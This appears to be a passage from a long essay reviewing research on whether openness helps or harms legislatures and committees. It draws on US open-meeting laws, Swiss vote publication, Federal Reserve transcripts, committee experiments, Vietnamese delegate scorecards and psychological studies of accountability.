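The Congressional Research Institute's *Why A Well-Functioning Legislature Requires a Balance of Sunshine and Secrecy* blames these reforms for much of what has gone wrong in Congress since. On this account, members in open mark-ups stopped speaking candidly and kept to the party line to please people outside. They also began to propose amendments on inflammatory subjects just to put opponents on the record. Some called these "November amendments", because the votes were used in attacks at the next election. By the late 1970s, they had slowed the House so much that its leaders began to restrict amendments, and ordinary members lost much of their chance to change a bill.

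Like Kogelmann, the institute also argues that lobbyists gained far more than citizens did from open meetings and recorded votes.

The story about amendments is specific and plausible, but it concerns recorded votes, not open meetings. The broader claim that the reforms caused gridlock rests largely on timing and participants' memories. Over the same decades, conservative southern voters moved from the Democrats to the Republicans, which would have pushed the parties apart whatever happened in committee. Lobbying grew sharply in the 1970s, but so did federal regulation, which gave companies more to lobby about. New campaign-finance laws also encouraged companies to set up political action committees. Comparing a single legislature before and after a reform cannot separate these causes.

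The institute points out that members negotiated two major bipartisan laws, the tax reform of 1986 and the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, behind closed doors. This suggests that privacy helps members compromise, but also that they could still find privacy when they wanted it, so open mark-ups had not made compromise impossible.

### Open-meeting laws in the states

American state legislatures offer a better test because they opened and closed their meetings at different times. Colorado's constitution has required open meetings since 1876, many states passed open-meeting laws in the 1970s, and Nebraska followed in 1998. Several legislatures exempted some or all of their own meetings from these laws, while city councils and school boards had to let the public in.

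Harden and Kirkland (2020), in *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?*, compared changes in states that opened or closed their legislatures with changes over the same years in states that did neither. If openness causes gridlock, an open legislature should pass fewer of its bills, finish its budget late more often and divide more sharply by party. Its spending should also stay fixed for long periods and then jump. They found virtually no meaningful effect on any of these outcomes.

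How reassuring that is depends on how large an effect must be to matter. Harden and Kirkland treat an effect as negligible if it is smaller than half a standard deviation, a measure of how much an outcome varies. For the share of bills passed, that is about nine percentage points. They recognised that this threshold might be too generous, so they also calculated the largest loss their estimates made plausible, which was about 107 fewer laws a year in an average legislature that considers 2,147 bills. Some people would think a loss of that size matters, but it is at the extreme end of the range. The central estimates are close to zero, and in one model open legislatures pass slightly more bills.

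Their evidence on party conflict is thinner. The data on polarisation begin in 1993 and those on party loyalty in 1995, when nearly every state already had an open-meeting law. The only legislature to adopt one after that was Nebraska's, which is nonpartisan. These tests therefore depend on a few legislatures that later closed some of their meetings, such as Ohio's, which exempted party caucuses in 2002. Closing meetings may not reverse the effect of opening them decades earlier, since members may keep the habits they learned in public.

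States also choose whether to open their legislatures, and those that did may have differed from the rest in ways that affect compromise. Harden and Kirkland tried several statistical methods to correct for this, and most gave similarly small effects. No such method can account for legislators who obey the law in committee but make their deals privately elsewhere. If many do, openness looks harmless because members have evaded it. The null result is therefore evidence against the prediction that openness causes gridlock, but not against the prediction that it leads members to hold private meetings beforehand.

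An average can also hide opposite effects in different places. *It's Transparent*, a master's thesis by Weeks, examines bills that members of both parties sponsored between 2010 and 2016. Weeks found signs that primary elections encourage or discourage cooperation between the parties depending on whether committees are open. Harden and Kirkland found little sign that their results varied between states.

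The claim about lobbyists has more support. Kirkland and Harden's *The Illusion of Accountability* links open legislatures to more organised interest groups. According to the University of Notre Dame's summary of their findings, *Research shows government transparency benefits special interest groups not citizenry*, more groups register to lobby in states with open meetings, and they give more money to sitting politicians. Citizens in those states are more satisfied but no better informed, and some are less likely to know which party controls the lower chamber.

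Lobbyists do not necessarily get more of what they want when more of them are present. Kirkland and Harden found that state policy followed public opinion equally closely whether meetings were open or closed. This is somewhat reassuring, but opinion surveys rarely ask about the small favours that lobbyists seek, such as a tax exemption for one industry. A legislature could grant many of these favours and still match public opinion on the issues that surveys cover.

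### Votes recovered from video

Switzerland's upper house, the Council of States, provides an unusually clean test of what happens when votes become easier to see. Its 46 members used to vote by a show of hands, and many feared that an electronic system would damage their habit of working across party lines. After a series of embarrassing counting errors, pressure from the press forced them to adopt one in spring 2014, halfway through a four-year term. The new system published each member's choice on several kinds of vote, including the final vote on a bill.

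Votes were already public before the reform. Anyone could sit in the gallery, and the parliament had posted videos of its sittings online since 2006. But to learn how a member had voted, an outsider had to find the recording and look for a raised hand. The reform made this information much easier to use.

Benesch, Bütler and Hofer (2016), in *Transparency in Parliamentary Voting*, recovered the votes from the old videos. They saw about 86 per cent of members' choices directly and worked out most of the rest from the published totals, leaving 3 per cent unknown. For comparison they used the lower house, which had published individual votes online since 2007 and takes its final vote on the same text on the same day. An unusually divisive bill or an approaching election would affect both houses, while the reform affected only one.

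They defined a party's line as the majority view of its members in the lower house, and counted how often members of each house departed from it. Before the reform, members of the upper house did so in about 10 per cent of final votes. The reform reduced this by 1.9 percentage points, about a fifth, so on an average bill roughly one more member of the chamber followed the party. The estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant by the usual test. It rises to 2.9 points and becomes significant if one session in 2012 is counted as already transparent because the press was checking the videos for errors.

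After publication, members who were about to retire did not change their behaviour, while those who wanted another term became more loyal to their parties. Among the members standing again, loyalty rose more in safe seats than in contested ones, although members in contested seats would have had more reason to change if voters had wanted stricter party discipline. Benesch and colleagues conclude that publication mainly helped parties to monitor their members. The two members from the same canton (a Swiss state) also began to vote together less often if they came from different parties. The researchers think that such agreement usually served the canton's typical voter, so they suspect that publication hurt voters, at least in the short run.

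The electronic system also displayed every vote on a large board in the chamber, so members may have been reacting to one another rather than to outsiders. Benesch and colleagues tested this by comparing members in the back row, whose votes had been harder for colleagues to see under the old system, with those in the front. They found that visibility to colleagues could not explain the result.

Only about 1 per cent of bills fail at the final vote, so a member can oppose one to make a point without changing the outcome. Most of the increase in party loyalty came from members who joined their party in voting no. Publication may have less effect when a vote could decide whether a bill passes, or more, because the party then cares about the result. The current version of the Council of States' standing orders (2003) goes further and requires the chamber to publish a list of names for every vote.

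### Where the findings agree and clash

When outsiders could observe them, politicians showed opponents less respect in debates, took more extreme opening positions in the Council of Ministers, and broke with their parties less often in the Swiss upper house. But Harden and Kirkland found that American states passed about as many laws, and finished their budgets about as punctually, in open sessions as in closed ones.

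Open sessions can encourage politicians to perform without preventing compromise, because politicians can do the two at different moments. A speech in the chamber, an opening demand and a vote on a bill that is certain to pass are easy ways to please an audience, since none of them settles the outcome. Openness would then reduce the honesty of public debate more than the number of laws passed. The state studies did not measure that honesty.

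Steiner's group measured how fully speakers justified their positions, while Naurin measured whether they argued from self-interest, so their findings on whether an audience improves arguments can both hold even though they seem to conflict. An audience can make people give more thorough reasons without making them argue for anyone else's interests. For example, a lobbyist who explains in public exactly how a tax would close three factories has given a complete reason, but it is still a self-interested one.

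The results differ most on party loyalty, which rose in Switzerland but showed no clear change in the American states. One possible reason is that the Swiss reform made individual votes easier to find, whereas the American laws opened meetings in legislatures that usually already recorded final votes by name. The two results may also be closer than they look. The Swiss increase was about two percentage points, and Harden and Kirkland count any change below about seven points as negligible. Most of their models are consistent with a rise of two points, and one of their alternative methods gives a rise of about four.

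## The Federal Reserve's transcripts, published five years late

Members of the closed committees in those studies knew that records were being kept. Officials may talk differently when they expect no reader at all, but researchers can only find out from a record that the speakers didn't know about, such as the one the US Federal Reserve has. Members of its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, believed for years that no full account of their debates survived. In 1993 they learned that one did, and members have since spoken knowing that outsiders will read their words about five years later.

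### The transcripts in the archive

The committee consists of seven governors, who work in Washington, and the presidents of twelve regional banks. All nineteen attend and speak, but only twelve vote at a time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, transcribed the tapes almost word for word, and then recorded over them. Most members did not know that the staff kept a copy of the transcript. One participant recalls in Forbes noticing the small microphones in the table and assuming they were for amplification.

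Henry Gonzalez, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Banking Committee, thought the Fed was far too secretive and proposed a bill calling for full transcripts. President Clinton opposed him. The Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability* quotes a September 1993 letter in which Clinton warned Gonzalez that the bill might undermine "market confidence in the Fed".

Most members learned about the archive in a conference call on 15 October 1993. Four days later, sixteen Fed officials testified before Gonzalez's committee, which had asked them what records they kept. The Texas Observer (1994) reported that none mentioned the transcripts. According to *Look Who's Talking Too*, an article hostile to the Fed, its chairman, Alan Greenspan, did tell the hearing that staff taped the meetings and later reused the tapes. This was true, but he left out the typed copies. Under growing pressure,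 the Fed agreed within weeks to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay.

The Fed took longer to decide what to do with future transcripts. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, date the formal decision to 2 February 1995, a year later than Iaryczower and colleagues do. Whichever date is right, members could guess from November 1993 onward that their own words would be published too.

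Politicians forced this change on the committee, and it surprised most of the members. It therefore comes close to an experiment in which the same people speak first in confidence and then for the record. But a few members had known about the transcripts earlier. Thomas Melzer, president of the St. Louis Fed, told Gonzalez that he would strongly oppose any literal record of the debates, and later testified that he had known since 1989. If such members were already choosing their words carefully, a comparison of the two periods will understate the effect of disclosure. When Hansen and colleagues left out four members who had known in advance, most of the effects they found became larger.

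### Fewer objections to the chairman

Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage tested a version of this fear. They could not rely on formal votes, because committee members who argued against the chairman's proposal often voted for it anyway. Meade therefore read the transcripts of 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 and noted whether each member had spoken for a higher or lower interest rate than Greenspan wanted. She and Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice dissent once they knew about the transcripts. In the paper's 2004 version, they reported the same change in discussions of the "bias", the committee's signal about where rates might go next.

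Swank and colleagues used Meade's data to count dissents among voting members in the four years before and the four years after 1993. Each period had 32 meetings and about 320 recorded opinions.

| Dissents | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Voiced by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Voiced by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Formal votes by governors | 16 | 2 |
| Formal votes by regional presidents | 19 | 11 |

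An easier economy does not seem to explain the drop. The committee changed interest rates five times in the first period and ten times in the second, and some of the later increases annoyed the Clinton administration. But the committee also gained new governors appointed by Clinton, and Greenspan may have become more dominant.

The formal votes are another reason for caution. The Fed was already publishing them before 1993, so the transcripts gave members no obvious new reason to avoid voting against the chairman. Yet formal dissents fell by 63 per cent, more than the 44 per cent fall in voiced dissents. Either something besides the transcripts made the committee more united, or members had begun to settle their differences before they met.

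The decline also appears in a longer record. Iaryczower and colleagues collected 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They counted a disagreement whenever a member's preferred rate differed from the chair's proposal by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Governors disagreed 29 per cent of the time under secrecy. After allowing for economic forecasts and members' backgrounds, the researchers estimate that the governors' rate then fell by about ten percentage points, and the regional presidents' rate by much less.

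### Longer speeches and fewer questions

Counting dissents cannot show whether members also prepared better, so Hansen and colleagues looked for both effects in what members said. They followed the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, from four years before it to four years after.

The researchers split each meeting into its two main discussions. In the first, members presented their views of the economy, usually after weeks of preparation, and Greenspan said little. In the second, he proposed a policy and the others responded. The researchers expected the discipline effect to be clearest in the first discussion and the conformity effect in the second, where members had a powerful person's opinion to agree with.

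Some of their measures are simple counts. For the rest they used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Nobody specifies the groups in advance, and a word can belong to more than one. "Growth", for instance, may come up in talk about output or about wages. The program produced forty topics, including inflation, trade and commodity prices, and estimated how much of each member's speech dealt with each one. Hansen and colleagues then checked which topics predicted the dissents that Meade had identified by hand, to focus on the language that revealed a member's views on policy.

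The average member changed as follows after November 1993:

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −15.7% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29.4% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53.2% | +44.6% |

In the policy discussion, the average member went from making about six statements per meeting to about five longer ones. Members seem to have brought prepared speeches full of figures and spent less time questioning one another. Hansen and colleagues mention a similar result from Woolley and Gardner, who found fewer speakers per hundred words of transcript.

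This did not necessarily make the debate less reasoned, since a count of the words that introduce premises and conclusions shows no independent effect of disclosure. But a speech written the night before can give many reasons without responding to the previous speaker.

Editing may account for part of the change. According to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts*, staff lightly edited speakers' words to help readers, starting with the 1994 meetings. If they removed short interruptions, the number of statements and questions would fall even if the meeting had been just as lively. Editing is much less likely to explain why members used 50% more numbers, or why their policy speeches grew by almost a third. The greater use of numbers might instead reflect fashions in economics. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a formula for setting interest rates, which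 may have made central bankers everywhere more technical.

### Newcomers and veterans

Editing, fashion and the state of the economy affected everyone at the same meetings, so Hansen and colleagues compared members with one another to isolate the effect of publication. Career concerns should matter most to newcomers, because outsiders know less about their ability. The researchers measured experience as years worked anywhere in the Federal Reserve system, and tested whether members changed more than colleagues with twenty more years of experience.

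In the discussion of the economy, newcomers' use of numbers rose, relative to veterans', by about half the old average. They also covered topics that their colleagues did not. Both changes suggest that newcomers prepared more. In the policy discussion, their use of numbers rose even more, but they made about a third fewer statements and asked about half as many questions, again relative to veterans. They also kept to a narrower range of topics, so they seem to have taken less part in the argument.

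As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, when nothing relevant had occurred. They found no statistically significant difference in newcomers' use of numbers, but the estimate for the discussion of the economy was almost as large as the estimate for the actual date. The October 1990 estimate was too imprecise to show that newcomers were already changing, but it makes their use of numbers a less convincing sign of better preparation.

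The evidence that newcomers dissented less is also fragile, because it relies on dissent predicted from the topics they discussed. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade's record of who dissented, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The fall in questions and statements is stronger evidence that newcomers held back.

### Measuring influence

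If newcomers knew more but said less, the committee might have gained or lost information overall. Hansen and colleagues tried to find out which by measuring influence, assuming that when a member says something informative, other members will take up the same topics afterwards.

The calculation resembles a ranking of academic papers by citations. The researchers measured how closely each member's topics in the discussion of the economy matched every other member's topics in the policy discussion that followed. They then scored each member's influence, giving more weight to topics taken up by colleagues who were influential themselves. They repeated the calculation from one meeting's policy discussion to the next, and also measured influence on Greenspan alone, because he largely decided policy.

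By these measures, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Within a meeting, the gain was about 2 to 7 per cent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. From one meeting to the next, newcomers' influence on Greenspan rose by about 2 to 12 per cent. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect and probably stronger.

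A newcomer who repeats the committee's usual topics will appear to influence the next meeting if the committee simply keeps discussing them, so conformity could raise the influence score between meetings. This is less of a problem within a meeting, where the calculation starts from the discussion in which newcomers had become less like their colleagues. But the gains in influence within meetings were small, and only one of the three similarity measures showed a significant increase in influence on Greenspan.

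Influence is also not the same as being right. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show that American monetary policy improved.

### Conversations before the meeting

Greenspan had predicted that disclosure would encourage "one-on-one pre-meeting discussions". Swank and colleagues think he was right. They also think the table of dissents fits their model, in which the governors confer before meetings without the regional presidents. The governors' voiced dissents fell by 71 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the presidents.

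They also quote the memoir of Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002. Meyer recalled that Greenspan at first visited the governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which policy he was leaning towards. Later Greenspan did this at the governors' own meeting on the Monday, the day before the full committee met. The regional presidents did not attend the Monday meeting. Meyer found the discussion there "a much truer give-and-take" than the prepared speeches that followed.

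Meyer's account is good evidence that pre-meetings took place, but not that the transcripts caused them. He joined more than two years after the disclosure, so he could not compare the Monday discussions with what governors had done before. Greenspan made his prediction while trying to prevent publication. The pattern in the dissents could also have arisen because the new governors agreed with Greenspan more often.

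Hansen and colleagues doubt that pre-meetings explain their results. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 restricts private decision-making by federal bodies, and the committee roughly follows the act's rules although it doesn't have to. When the researchers excluded every governor except Greenspan, the differences between newcomers and veterans became stronger. This shows that regional presidents changed how they spoke even though they took no part in the governors' discussions. Because this test leaves out the other governors, it cannot rule out that they moved their debate elsewhere.

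The official meeting still involved some real deliberation. Meyer wrote that he listened closely to his colleagues because an argument made at one meeting could change the policy at the next.

### Estimating the value of disclosure

None of these comparisons shows whether the committee made better decisions. Iaryczower and colleagues try to estimate this with a structural model. They assume how members decide, then find the motives that best fit the members' recorded choices.

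In the model, the economy is either in a boom, which calls for a higher interest rate, or in a recession, which calls for a lower one. Only experts see the true state, and they always recommend the right policy. The researchers estimate that any given member has about an even chance of being one. The other members each have a private clue of varying quality, and would like the public to take them for experts. Such a member recommends the higher rate if

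probability of a boom, given the clue ≥ π + Δ × R

Here π is the probability of a boom that the member would require to recommend the higher rate if reputation didn't matter. It is low for a member who fears inflation and high for one who fears unemployment. Δ is the weight the member places on reputation, and R is the expected gain in reputation from recommending the lower rate instead of the higher one.

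Suppose a member who fears inflation has a π of 0.4. If the public can read individual recommendations, it will expect him to favour high rates whatever the evidence, so recommending a low rate suggests that he knows something. If R is 0.02 and Δ is 5, his threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and he now treats the two risks equally. The model assumes that under secrecy the public sees only the committee's decision. His recommendation then affects his reputation only if it changes that decision, so R is usually close to zero and he follows his bias.

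The 1993 change lets the researchers distinguish bias from concern for reputation. They assume that a given kind of member has the same π, Δ and quality of information in both periods, so a shift in the threshold under similar economic conditions must come from the change in what the public can see.

They estimate that disclosure makes a correct recommendation more likely, at least if mistakes in booms and recessions are considered equally bad. The main reason is that members suppress their biases to look like experts. Those who usually want high rates become more willing to recommend low ones, and vice versa. Disclosure also makes members more likely to contradict public expectations just to appear well informed, but the harm from this is smaller than the benefit of suppressing bias.

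Secrecy works better in booms, when disclosure causes some mistakes by making members more cautious about recommending high rates. The same caution prevents some mistakes in recessions, and the estimated gain there is large enough to make disclosure better on average. But someone who worried mainly about inflation might reasonably prefer a closed committee.

Disclosure also made the regional presidents more responsive to their home districts. After 1993, but not before, a president was more likely to want lower interest rates if local unemployment was above the national average. A typical president recommended a rate 0.14 percentage points above the one adopted when local unemployment was at its lowest relative to the rest of the country, and 0.14 points below it when local unemployment was at its highest. In simulations, larger regional differences made recommendations less accurate under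 disclosure and had no effect under secrecy. The presidents may have been trying to please a local audience, as ministers in Brussels do when outsiders can observe them.

The favourable verdict on disclosure depends on how the researchers define a correct recommendation. They cannot observe the true state of the economy, so they infer it from economic forecasts and from the pattern of agreement among members' recommendations. They do not judge recommendations by what later happened to prices or jobs. The model treats the recommendations as simultaneous, but Greenspan spoke first and the others heard him before giving theirs. If members copied him more after 1993, the researchers could have mistaken some of that agreement for shared knowledge of the economy and made disclosure look better than it was.

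Iaryczower and colleagues also disagree with Hansen and colleagues about why disclosure helps. Their model leaves out preparation, on the grounds that members have large staffs and important decisions to make in any case. Hansen and colleagues think preparation is the main benefit. They also suspect that regional presidents care more about their careers than governors do, while Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the typical governor puts more weight on reputation. Both papers favour disclosure, but they support each other less than they seem to because they rely on different mechanisms.

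### Why a delay of five years matters

Members changed how they spoke as soon as they learned that transcripts would be published after five years, even though by then readers could not influence the decisions and traders could not profit from them. This is probably because five years is short compared with a career, so members would still have reputations to protect when the transcripts came out. A governor's full term lasts fourteen years, and regional presidents serve renewable five-year terms. Greenspan was still chairman when the Fed published what he had said in 1998.

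A committee can also choose which part of its debate to disclose. The Bank of England's rate-setters used to argue freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared explanations on the second. In 2015 the Bank promised to publish transcripts of the second day after eight years, and to keep the first day closed. Hansen and colleagues approve, because members can prepare for the published session without guarding their words while they are still thinking. But readers cannot check whether the reasons given on the second day were the ones that persuaded anybody on the first.

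Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, reviewed the Bank of England's disclosure rules in 2014 and cited *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* in a 2016 chapter on how committees deliberate. Under him, the Fed has reduced its public communication in 2026. A central bank can say less about its plans and still publish full transcripts of its debates later, but until then the public has less to judge it by.

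The economist Robert Hetzel wants the Fed to release its transcripts sooner. Earlier publication would let Congress question more officials about their decisions while they were still in the same jobs. It might also make officials more guarded, but how much more is hard to judge from the events of 1993, which replaced an expectation of permanent secrecy with a five-year delay. The Fed has never tried a delay of one or two years.

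## Laboratory and field experiments on being watched

Researchers studying the Federal Reserve cannot see what each member privately knew, so they have to infer who held something back. In a laboratory, experimenters give participants the information, so they can tell who lied about it. Outside the laboratory, researchers have publicised the records of randomly chosen politicians and given members of the public different accounts of how officials reached a decision.

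### Two voters and an observer

Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested how career concerns affect committees of two. In the working-paper version (2015), they describe sessions with 132 students in Zurich. In each of twenty rounds, a fair coin toss selected a red or a blue jar, and two students had to decide which it was. Blue was the status quo, and the committee chose red only if both members voted for it.

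Each member saw one ball and had a one in four chance of being well informed, in which case the ball was always the right colour. Otherwise it came from a jar with eleven balls of the right colour and nine of the wrong one, so it was correct 55 per cent of the time. Members knew how good their own information was, but not their partner's. They announced a colour to each other, chatted for about 90 seconds, and voted. A third student, the observer, then learned the right answer and estimated how likely each member was to be well informed. Members earned money only from that estimate, not from a correct decision.

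In the closed version, the observer saw only the committee's decision. In a second version she also saw how each member had voted, and in a third she could read the announcements and the chat as well.

| What the observer saw | Errors when the jar was blue (needless change) | Errors when the jar was red (missed change) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Decision and votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
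| Decision, votes and talk | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

Chance could explain the six-point gap in overall error rate between the closed and fully open committees, but it is very unlikely to explain the jump in missed changes.

In a closed committee, the observer has to give both members the same estimate, so the members gain by pooling what they know. More than nine in ten told their partner how good their information was, and almost none of them lied. When the observer could read the chat, admitting to weak information cost members money. Only half of them said anything about how good their information was, and about half of those who claimed to be well informed were lying, so their partners could no longer tell whose information to trust.

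The open setting also discouraged weakly informed members from changing their minds. A well-informed member has no reason to announce one colour and vote for the other, so anyone who does so reveals that he was unsure. Many weakly informed members therefore voted for the colour they had seen even when the evidence favoured the other. When a well-informed member saw red and a weakly informed one saw blue, closed committees were always right, but fully open ones were wrong 45 per cent of the time.

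The students were still more honest than the model predicts. If they had claimed to be well informed regardless of what they knew, three quarters of those claims would have been false. Fehrler and Hughes think that some people dislike lying. But the share of members in open committees who admitted to weak information fell from 12.9 per cent in the first ten rounds to 6.8 per cent in the last ten. Members of a committee that sits for years may therefore be less candid than these students were.

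In theory, the committees with published votes and private talk should have made as few mistakes as closed ones, but they made many more than predicted. Well-informed members lied to their partners about the colour they had seen 19 per cent of the time. The observer judged each member by his own vote, so misleading a partner carried no penalty and could make the liar look better by comparison. A committee that holds a private pre-meeting and then votes in public has the same structure, so its members may not be honest even in private if they are competing for individual credit.

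Openness could still suit a principal (the person or public for whom the committee decides) who fears wrong changes. Open committees rarely reach the unanimity that a change requires, so they make fewer needless changes but miss more good ones. Given the error rates in the table, the fully open committee is better once a needless change does about twice as much harm as a missed one. In the experiment the ratio was three to one, and observers earned slightly more from the decisions of open committees, though the difference was not statistically significant. A regulator worried about approving a harmful medicine might accept this trade-off, although its committee would be cautious because the members could not agree, not because they understood the evidence better.

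As in Prat's model, members did not have to work for their evidence, so this experiment could not detect a discipline effect. It also exaggerates career concerns, since most officials care at least a little about being right. It is still closely relevant to later review. The observer could follow the open chat live but could not interrupt it, and she scored the members only after the vote, when she could reread every word. Members expected this review of the full record from the start, and that was enough to make them hide what they knew. But the review came within minutes, from someone who had learned the right answer. Officials may worry less about a reviewer who arrives years later and has to guess the right answer.

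### Scorecards for Vietnamese delegates

Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, ran an experiment on delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly. Vietnam is a one-party state, but its elections usually have more candidates than seats, and delegates can question ministers twice a year. Television already showed parts of these sessions. The assembly also posted transcripts online, but in files of two hundred pages or more, so finding what one delegate had said took a long time.

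The researchers worked with VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper, which created web pages for 144 delegates chosen at random from 463. During the June 2010 session, the newspaper updated each page daily with the delegate's speeches and questions. A scorecard showed how many of the delegate's questions were critical of the government and how the delegate compared with colleagues. The newspaper also sent each of the 144 a letter about the page, so they knew people could easily check on them.

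On average, the pages changed neither the number of questions delegates asked nor the share that were critical. Malesky and colleagues then compared provinces with different levels of internet access. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, which had about eight internet subscriptions per hundred people, they measured changes from the previous session and estimated that having a page reduced the number of questions a delegate asked by about one and the critical share by about 12 percentage points. Both estimates shrank by more than half when they used the average of five earlier sessions as the baseline.

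In places with good internet access, delegates with pages also gave more speeches in debates on legislation, where they did not have to confront a minister. They seem to have worked harder on safe subjects and said less on dangerous ones, so the publicity may have produced both a discipline effect and a conformity effect.

The economist James Anderson drew the opposite lesson from the same figures. In a World Bank paper, Anderson (2013), in *Sunshine works*, argues that they predict a positive overall effect. In the researchers' most detailed comparison with the previous session, the effect of a page on the number of questions is

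0.271 − 0.179 × (internet subscriptions per hundred people)

The predicted effect is negative only where there are more than about 1.5 subscriptions per hundred people, and the average delegate's province had about 1.3. Anderson calculates that more than 80 per cent of delegates worked in places where the predicted effect was positive, though not statistically significant. He is right that the experiment does not show that publicity silenced the typical delegate, but it doesn't show that publicity helped either. Losing criticism from the two largest cities could also matter a great deal, even if most delegates came from elsewhere.

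Anderson also objects to how the researchers interpreted internet access and to differences between the two groups before the experiment began. The researchers chose delegates at random but could not assign internet access at random, and large cities differ from rural provinces in many other ways. In the five earlier sessions, the chosen delegates had asked an average of 2.3 questions each, compared with 1.7 for the rest. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance, but it gave the chosen group's average more room to drop. Judging by the averages, only about one delegate in ten asked any questions in June 2010, so a few talkative city delegates could account for much of the estimated drop.

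In the 2011 election, a year later, delegates with pages were about ten percentage points less likely to keep their seats, mainly because officials did not renominate them. Among those who ran again, delegates who had asked more questions tended to face more competition for each seat. The researchers found no sign that voters had reacted to the pages. In Bovens's terms, the forum that mattered was the party leadership, which did not want ministers embarrassed in public.

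Publicity may work differently where voters can remove their representatives. Malesky and colleagues cite a pilot study in Uganda by Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein, in which members of parliament whose scorecards would be published became 50 per cent more likely to take part in later sessions.

The Vietnamese delegates faced punishment long after they had spoken, so fear of later consequences could have been enough to quieten them. But readers could also follow the web pages from day to day, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that scrutiny from the effect of fear.

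### Explaining a decision to the public

Supporters of openness also hope that people will accept decisions more readily if they can see how officials made them. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, tested this with vignettes. Participants read short, invented accounts of representatives making decisions at a school, with varying amounts of information about how the representatives had reached them.

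Readers were more willing to accept the procedure if they learned the reasoning behind the decision, even if they did not see the debate. Representatives who met behind closed doors and carefully explained themselves afterwards gained much of the acceptance that full openness brought. Full openness did better only when it revealed a respectful, rational discussion close to Habermas's ideal. Explaining the reasons for a decision (rationale transparency) can therefore often replace showing the debate (process transparency) as a way to gain acceptance.

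But people can accept a decision they shouldn't. De Fine Licht and Naurin point out that officials can benefit from merely appearing open, and that a fall in public acceptance may be a good thing if openness has exposed misconduct. Readers of a vignette also have less cause to doubt that a committee's reasons are genuine than the public does with a real committee.

The effect of transparency may also depend on the subject of the decision. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014) describes a later experiment with 1,032 participants that compared showing people the whole process with giving them reasons afterwards, across several policy areas. De Fine Licht (2014) presents this work in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* and argues that transparency is less effective when a decision involves trade-offs over human life or well-being. For example, a health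 authority that explains why it will not pay for a cancer drug also reminds people that it has put a price on someone's life.

Secrecy can also reduce support for a policy. The European Union's trade negotiations with the United States and Canada had drawn complaints about secrecy, and *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* tested whether such complaints affect people's views of the resulting policy. In a survey experiment on a representative panel of Germans, respondents supported a policy less when the negotiations behind it were not transparent. This result is compatible with the school experiments if people mainly dislike secret negotiations that nobody explains to them.

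### Warned before or after deciding

Officials who must explain their decisions afterwards may satisfy the public without deciding any better. Psychologists have found that the effect of accountability on people's thinking depends heavily on when they learn that they will have to explain themselves. By accountability, these psychologists mean pressure to justify one's views to others. This is broader than Bovens's definition because the audience may have no power to impose consequences.

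In a 1983 experiment, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people to read the evidence in a criminal case and judge whether the defendant was guilty. Some read the evidence against him first, and others the evidence in his favour. People who did not have to justify their verdicts gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdicts did not show this bias. When people learned this only after reading the evidence, the bias remained, probably because it was too late to change how they read.

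*Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), a paper on the harm that accountability can do, summarises several experiments of this kind. People who expect to face an audience with unknown opinions often engage in "preemptive self-criticism". They imagine the objections a well-informed listener might raise, and pay more attention to evidence that doesn't fit. In one experiment, participants became less overconfident and more accurately predicted how other people had answered a personality test.

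People who have already taken a position tend to defend it. Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked students to discuss political questions and justify their views. Students who had first committed to an answer spent most of their effort supporting it. Uncommitted students who knew the audience's politics took the easier course of moving towards the audience's opinion.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on accountability and found that it can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. They concluded that people are most self-critical when they learn, before forming any opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their judgements. Tetlock told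 Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

The best experimental argument for accountability after the fact is that a review officials expect from the start meets the condition about timing. The other conditions are harder to meet. The Vietnamese delegates knew that the party disliked public embarrassment, and the Fed's members usually knew what Greenspan wanted. In a standing committee, members who expect a review have nothing to defend at the first meeting, but by the tenth they have nine earlier decisions to justify and may think more like the students who had already committed themselves.

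Thinking harder can also make people's judgements worse. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to make predictions about strangers, such as the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also received irrelevant facts, for example that he played tennis a few times a month. These facts made their predictions less extreme, and the effect was stronger in participants who expected to justify their predictions. Those participants also responded more strongly to additional relevant facts, so accountability had not simply made them cautious. They used more of the information they had, without getting better at telling which of it was useful. Fed members quoted far more numbers after 1993, and this experiment is a reason not to assume that the extra numbers improved their judgement.

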